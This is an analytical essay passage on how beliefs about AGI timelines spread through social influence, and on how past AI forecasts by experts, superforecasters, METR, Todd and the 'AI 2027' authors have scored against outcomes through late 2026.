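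They also simulated the opposite mistake, in which copying looks like individual judgement. People in two loosely connected groups began with choices made by coin toss, then repeatedly copied a random neighbour. After a while, one choice became typical of one group, although nothing about the group favoured it, and later the pattern reversed. Similarly, if most AI engineers expect AGI soon and most economists don't, the cause could be copying within each profession rather than what engineers know about AI or what economists know about economies.

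### One week after a model release

Suppose a company releases a new model on Monday, and by Sunday 100 members of an online forum have moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The same evidence reached them all | Dates move after test results come out, including among people with no contact with the forum |
| They influenced one another | Dates move after those of the people they follow, whether or not they read the results |
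| They were already alike | Members who share assumptions or use the same tools move together, even if they never interact |

Influence, similarity and shared surroundings probably all operate at once. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes the last two as nearly ubiquitous in studies of social networks. People can also influence each other by sharing evidence. A friend who posts a chart of test results passes on the results as well as an opinion.

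Manski recommends first asking what the data show with as few assumptions as possible, even if the answer is only a range. Suppose 35 of the 100 posted their new date before seeing anyone else's. Another 20 say they haven't tried the model or seen any test results, and changed their minds after reading other members' opinions. If all of them are telling the truth, between 20 and 65 people changed their dates because of others. Giving a single figure would require an assumption about the remaining 45. Conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

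### Separating evidence from influence

The easiest clue to check is when people changed their minds. If most members of a forum changed their forecasts within an hour of a new model's announcement, they were reacting to the announcement, because nobody had had time to test the model. If they changed their forecasts after independent results appeared two weeks later, the results probably mattered more, though some people may have waited to see what others made of them. A change in the opposite direction from most people's is stronger evidence that someone wasn't just following others. In 2025, when "AI 2027" was going viral, one of its authors wrote in the LessWrong discussion that their timeline had lengthened by about a year.

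Another approach is to look for a person who is just as similar but can't have had any influence. Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis did this in 2008 to study why men often die soon after their wives. Current and former couples both tend to have similar health and habits, but the death of an ex-wife had no comparable effect. In the forum, researchers could compare each member's friends with equally similar strangers whose posts the member never sees. If 30% of members move their date within a week of a friend moving theirs, and 24% within a week of such a stranger moving theirs, influence explains about 6 percentage points.

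Researchers often try instead to measure every way friends are alike. In 2009 Sinan Aral and colleagues matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics and found that similarity explained more than half of what had looked like contagion. Shalizi and Thomas point out that some of the rest could come from unmeasured similarities. Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, matched people on whom they follow and argues that as a message gets further from its source, influence weakens and similarity matters more. As described earlier, Flynn and Sastry used changes in chief executive as another way to find shifts in outlook with an outside cause.

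A randomized experiment would be more convincing than the other methods. Researchers could show one group the new model's test results, tell a second group only that thousands of people now expect advanced AI sooner, give a third group both pieces of information, and give a fourth neither. If the second group changes its views as much as the first, a popular but unfounded claim could have persuaded people too. The weakness of this experiment is that people care less about what strangers think than about what their friends and colleagues think.

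A group that wants to understand its own beliefs can collect members' estimates before anyone talks. Their average estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 might be 30% at first, 38% after each member has read the test results alone, and 50% after a discussion. In that case, the discussion raised the average by 12 points, compared with 8 for the reading. Since a discussion may contain good arguments, the exercise could be repeated with several groups, half exchanging only their reasons and half only their estimates. If people who see only estimates move as far as those who see only reasons, most of them are deferring to others.

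One can also trace a claim to its source, which guards against the double counting described earlier. In *Exploring the Complex Pattern of Information Spreading in Online Blog Communities*, researchers reconstructed 880,195 trees of blog posts. They started with posts that others linked to but that contained no links themselves, then followed the links forward. Social media is harder to trace. X credits every repost to the original author, so researchers have to guess the route a post took. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

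Shared mistakes are particularly useful evidence that people copied a claim from one another. Scholars can often tell that two medieval manuscripts have a common source because both contain the same slips. Similarly, if ten articles all turn METR's guess of 80% into "almost all", their writers probably got it from one another. An outdated statistic that critics of AI keep repeating is also evidence of copying.

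Comparing claims that are equally appealing but not equally well supported comes closest to measuring the probabilities in Bayes' rule. One pair could be Matt Shumer's announcement of Reflection 70B, whose results nobody could reproduce, and the launch of a similar model that performed as advertised. People who don't know which claims held up would first have to rate them as equally exciting. If 18 of 30 supported claims and 15 of 30 unsupported ones went viral, the estimated probabilities of going viral would be 0.6 and 0.5, but with so few claims the difference could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take nearly 400 claims of each kind, which is probably more than anyone could find.

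### Doubt spreads too

Scepticism also brings social rewards. A person who says the excitement will pass sounds experienced, and a former believer who says so is interesting. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* is a follow-up by a blogger who had publicly given up on AI doom. Hundreds of people responded to the original post, which was unusual for the blog. By the calculation above, if "AI has hit a wall" is nearly as likely to go viral when it is false as when it is true, its popularity is no better evidence than a warning's.

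Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon may still spread more easily than forecasts that it will arrive later. Valentine, who joined the community in 2011, heard almost entirely about AGI in the next few years, and was surprised when a commenter said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. If the commenter was right, the most repeated forecasts had misled even a longtime insider about what others believed. Another commenter accepted that there may be good reasons to prepare for early dates, but argued that those reasons are not why early dates get attention. That commenter advised discounting fully for the attention first, and then deciding how much extra weight the early scenarios deserve.

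Williams, who is sympathetic to doubts about imminent superintelligence, proposes conditions for doubting it responsibly. A responsible sceptic doesn't call current systems "stochastic parrots", deny that AI can do things it already does, confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. These conditions also provide a rough test of whether a sceptic has copied the belief, because someone who repeats a dismissive phrase from 2021 without having tried a recent model is passing on other people's conclusions.

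Williams also thinks it reasonable to start out doubtful, since crazy things rarely happen. That is fair, but evidence should still change the initial estimate. Someone who gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, then sees evidence twenty times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, should raise that estimate to about 17%. Williams accepts that none of the arguments for doubt is decisive.

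Williams defends the believers by noting that many are very clever and well informed. Like the argument that believers have something to sell, this judges a view by who holds it, so it needs the same check: whether such people would hold the view if it were false. Perhaps some would, since many of them read the same forums and trust the same few forecasters. Williams also notes that believers have predicted AI's abilities better than many of their critics. This argument is stronger because it depends on how their predictions turned out.

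### Deciding in advance what would change one's mind

A person who looks for evidence only after the fact can usually find a reason to keep believing. To prevent this, Valentine proposed in mid-2025 that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today". Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price, which an investor gives before any loss occurs.

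The main objection in the replies was to the date. One commenter estimated that 2028 was too early to test about 80% of the registered predictions. To see why the date matters, suppose a reader starts with 50% confidence in a sceptic who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2028, and 50% in a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance. If it doesn't arrive, her confidence in the forecaster should fall to 34%. If the forecaster expected AGI in the 2030s and gave it only a 10% chance before 2028, her confidence should fall only to 49%. Another commenter thought 2032 or 2034 would be more sensible, because growth in computing power was likely to slow by about 2030 unless AI had transformed the economy by then. Valentine replied that waiting so long could mean years of pointless fear, and asked for predictions that people could check sooner.

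The condition is a bigger problem than the date. Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", and elsewhere in the post called for a rethink if by 2028 there is more evidence of "increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". As of late 2026, the first version is hardly met, since AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the second is, because the warnings have grown louder and no catastrophe has happened. If 2028 looks like this, each side will be able to quote the version that supports it.

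Valentine also saw that the forecast in "AI 2027" might fail because people heeded its warning, and asked how anyone could tell. If the warning worked, there should be evidence, such as a law, an agreement between governments or a company's decision not to build a model it could have built. If progress falls short of the forecast while everyone is still racing, the forecast was simply wrong.

A better test has a measurement, a threshold and a consequence. One commenter suggested watching whether companies start building five-gigawatt training systems in 2027 and 2028. METR's task lengths would also work. They will grow eightfold during 2027 if they double every four months, but only twofold if they double once a year. A believer could promise now to move their predicted date for AGI three years later if growth is less than threefold, and a sceptic who expects a slowdown could promise to move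 theirs earlier if it is more than sixfold. This would not test sceptics like Williams, who accept that abilities are improving quickly but doubt that the world will change as fast. They would need to name a figure for something else, such as unemployment or economic growth.

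## How the forecasts have scored so far

The target dates of many AI forecasts have already passed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and people have made dated predictions about AI ever since. In recent years, researchers have also asked large groups the same precise questions, which lets them compare the groups' accuracy.

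### Keeping score

A forecast can be scored only if people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it came true. "An AI system will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025" meets this standard, but "AI will transform mathematics by 2030" is too vague.

Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) predict when an AI system, working independently, will settle one of seven famous mathematical problems and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 the median answer of 17 forecasters was December 2035. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. But the question's precise wording keeps it open until a journal publishes a proof, so a forecaster who was right about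 AI could still lose points because peer review was slow.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, which is close to the worst possible. Specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and scored 0.84. One bad score doesn't prove bad judgement, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

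When a forecast is a date, one can instead measure the error in years, which can give a very different impression. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast scores a respectable 0.16, although the solution came about fourteen years before the deadline. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits he gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which scores 0.86. Scores are comparable only when people answer the same question, and Todd's deadline was much earlier, so his worse score does not necessarily mean he was more sceptical than the panel.

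A forecast should also beat a simple rule that requires no expertise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Individual forecasters didn't beat the rule "nothing will change" or the rule "the current trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The group's median forecasts were much more accurate than a typical member's, but they didn't beat the trend rule either.

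### Eighteen months of underestimates

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared different groups' forecasts with AI's progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen.

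| Question | Forecast | Result, as Todd reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
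| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on employment and economic output by now | Small (most forecasters) | Small |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were too low, but most people's were even lower. He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how fast a test score rises when it keeps doubling. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every year reaches 32% after four years, but someone who sees only the two-point gain in the first year might expect 10%.

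Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he chose which questions to discuss, he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and his case looks stronger if others were too cautious. His clearest examples also come from tests in mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. But he lists his own misses, and the Forecasting Research Institute's data mostly support him.

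Four questions about AI ability from the 2022 tournament can now be scored, one on the International Mathematical Olympiad and three on written tests. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are much weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four independent failures would be. The superforecasters also didn't underestimate progress in every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, they were about as accurate as the specialists.

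The institute also runs the newer panel that Murphy and colleagues describe. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, many of whom earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a government-funded forecasting tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

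The experts' median almost exactly matches the old trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, though that figure is for tasks that AI completes half the time. With 8.4 months of the year left, that trend gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or 3.4 hours. A doubling time of four months gives 6.4 hours, close to the 6 hours that Todd predicted. The panellists may not have done this calculation, but they seem to have expected the recent speed-up to fade. Extending the trend is therefore not quite a neutral rule, because the forecaster has to choose which trend to extend.

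Extending a trend worked well for predicting AI's own forecasting ability. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026. In July 2026 it announced that AI had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Only a year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best models couldn't compete. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes another competition, in which professionals led a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The 0.26-point gap could easily be chance.

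By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, the length of tasks AI can manage would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by September 2027.

### Mathematics

AI researchers made the biggest error in Todd's comparison. In a December 2024 survey, their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's announcement came 28 years before that date.

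The results of the survey introduced in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* were similar to an earlier survey's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked the same question in late 2023 and got an estimate of 27 years, or about 2050. Each of that survey's 39 tasks received around 250 estimates. The researchers expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of the top mathematical journals only slightly sooner, in 22 years.

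Part of the error might come from how Grace and colleagues asked the question. Half the respondents gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. For human-level AI, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34. But even halving the 27-year estimate for mathematics gives a date of 2037.

Hardly anyone did better, though Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who predicted the breakthrough in July 2025. The critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but one striking success is weak evidence of skill, because many well-known people make bold predictions about AI and a few will be right by luck.

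The choice of test also affects how impressive AI's progress looks. AI now solves 94% of FrontierMath's main problems, which have known answers. A separate FrontierMath collection contains problems that no mathematician had solved. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, ten of the collection's 49 problems had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. The ten included six of the 22 problems ranked as moderately interesting and one of the three ranked as breakthroughs. This 20% success rate sounds far less dramatic than 94%, even though everyone who had previously tried these problems had failed. Todd admits he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions and having new ideas.

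### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a story with dates and figures, so its authors can compare its pace with that of real events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes that take 13 months in the story were taking about 20. In July they raised the figure to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

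The average hides large differences:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in the length of coding tasks | Pace set to 1 | 1.04 or 0.66 |

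Task length has two grades because the graph the team first published contained an error. AI kept up with the curve the team's model should have produced but fell behind the published one. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. If they had counted every prediction equally, the February figure would have been 75%, or 84% using the median.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027 would become 32, and this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be later, because they expected computing power and staff at AI companies to grow more slowly.

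Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, although they published a spreadsheet of the quantitative ones so that others could check. They judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but predictions of that kind leave more room for generous grading. For example, in the story, companies give coding agents instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. They didn't think many people worked that way, but counted the prediction as right in spirit because agents had become more independent.

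A grade of 65% or 75% is still rather good for a scenario that was meant to be on the fast side. But 2025 was the easy part to predict, since most of that year's events continued existing trends. The scenario is famous for predicting that AI will take over AI research and that progress will then explode. The evidence on this prediction has changed a lot in a short time. In February the team thought AI was speeding up research less than the scenario said, but by November it thought the speedup was several months ahead of the scenario.

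### Famous predictions, recent and old

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, is much harsher than Todd's assessment. It tracks eleven of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five and found only one correct, Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The failures were Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and one by Geoffrey Hinton about radiologists.

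Five cases are far too few to calculate a success rate, and the website names no author and uses two AI models to check its verdicts. But its results don't necessarily contradict Todd's. A forecast that comes true a year late counts as a miss if forecasts are scored yes or no, but as a small error if they are scored by how far off the date was. The most prominent predictions are also likely to be the most extreme.

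Whether Hinton's 2016 forecast counts as wrong depends on which part of it is graded. He said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists. The website marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That is a fair judgement of his career advice, but the number of radiologists is weak evidence of whether AI could read scans better than they could, which is the claim he put a date on.

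Predictions from earlier booms mostly came true very late or not at all. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline in Simon and Newell's forecast. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which did not happen.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts. This suggests that many people chose dates near enough to matter but far enough away that they would not soon be proved wrong.

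The failure of past AGI forecasts is a good reason to start out doubtful about today's, but it can't show that the next one will fail too. Until AGI exists, every expired prediction of its arrival must be wrong, and everyone who said "not yet" must be right. That would be as true a month before AGI arrived as it was in 1970.

Sceptics have also made wrong forecasts. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. The machine that beat the world champion in 1997, later than Simon and Newell had predicted, could only play chess.

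### Ability and its effects on work

When METR introduced its task-length measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that AI's abilities were clearly growing very rapidly in some sense, but that it was unclear what this meant for the real world. At the time, AI could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled office work such as remote executive assistance.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, finds that the length of tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026, though the comparison is rough because METR has changed its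 tasks since March 2025. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, which she soon decided was much too low, now looks quite close.

A computer can check the answers to these tasks, which also makes it easier to train AI to do them. METR found AI weaker at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he wasn't surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

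In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. So a forecaster could predict benchmark scores perfectly and still be wrong about which model is more useful at work.

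Even a model that could do a job wouldn't necessarily change the economy at once. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will mostly determine how fast its effects arrive. A hospital that buys an AI system still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for errors.

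Claims of sudden mass unemployment have not come true so far. American unemployment was still low in November 2026, and Todd sees no large effect on jobs or output. But the dates given in some of the best-known warnings have not passed. Amodei gave a range ending in May 2030 for the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, and the Citrini scenario is set in 2028.

This fits the account by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, but people used AI for more of their work than most forecasters expected, and AI companies earned more. Unemployment can stay low despite this adoption because AI's share of work is still small. If AI helps with 5.7% of tasks and cuts the time for each by a third, it saves about 2% of all working time, which a company can easily absorb without dismissing anybody. If it helped with half of all tasks, the saving would be about 17%, so today's low unemployment is weak evidence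 about the 2030s.

### Forecasts for the middle of the century

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast a much broader milestone, AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

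Both dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. If that happens, experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Combining these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier, though they have changed a lot. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November, the group expected AI that could replace the best human research team to arrive in 2027. Some of the gap between that forecast and the panel's comes from different definitions, since a system could excel at AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer at handling clients, but the gap is too wide for definitions to explain all of it. Murphy and colleagues found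 that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts on all subjects came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel's record on short-run questions is a reason to move its dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. If AI is improving twice as fast as the experts assumed, a wait of 24 years becomes 12, and AGI arrives in 2038. That calculation assumes the remaining obstacles are like the ones AI has already overcome. If the hardest part is judgement, or work where nobody can check the answer, fast progress in mathematics may not bring AGI much closer.

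The panellists' views have changed only a little. In 2025 and 2026 they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity and 9 one as important as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### From test scores to superintelligence

The 2022 tournament offers little evidence that people who predicted AI's test scores well are also right about what comes next. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views of the long-term risks to humanity and found almost no correlation.

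Two people can have identical records and still disagree about superintelligence. Suppose both say there is a 90% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030. One thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, and the other says 10%. Their forecasts that both steps will happen are therefore 72% and 9%. If AI does automate its own research by 2030, both will get the same excellent score for predicting it, and we will not be able to tell from that score which of them is right about superintelligence.

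AI researchers disagree about whether AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 who judged this argument in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), about 29% thought it likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely. On a related question, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would appear within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance within thirty. These researchers expected progress in mathematics to come much later than it did, so they may be too cautious here as well, but nobody can score these forecasts until human-level AI exists.

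METR's findings about Anthropic provide some earlier evidence. Davidson points out that progress may have sped up because AI supplied more research labour, or because improvements had become easier to find, for example through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anyone who doubts that AI's labour explains the speed-up must therefore give more weight to easier improvements. Either change would strengthen the loop in which AI improves AI, but the loop might not keep accelerating if companies stopped adding computing power.

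More of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.
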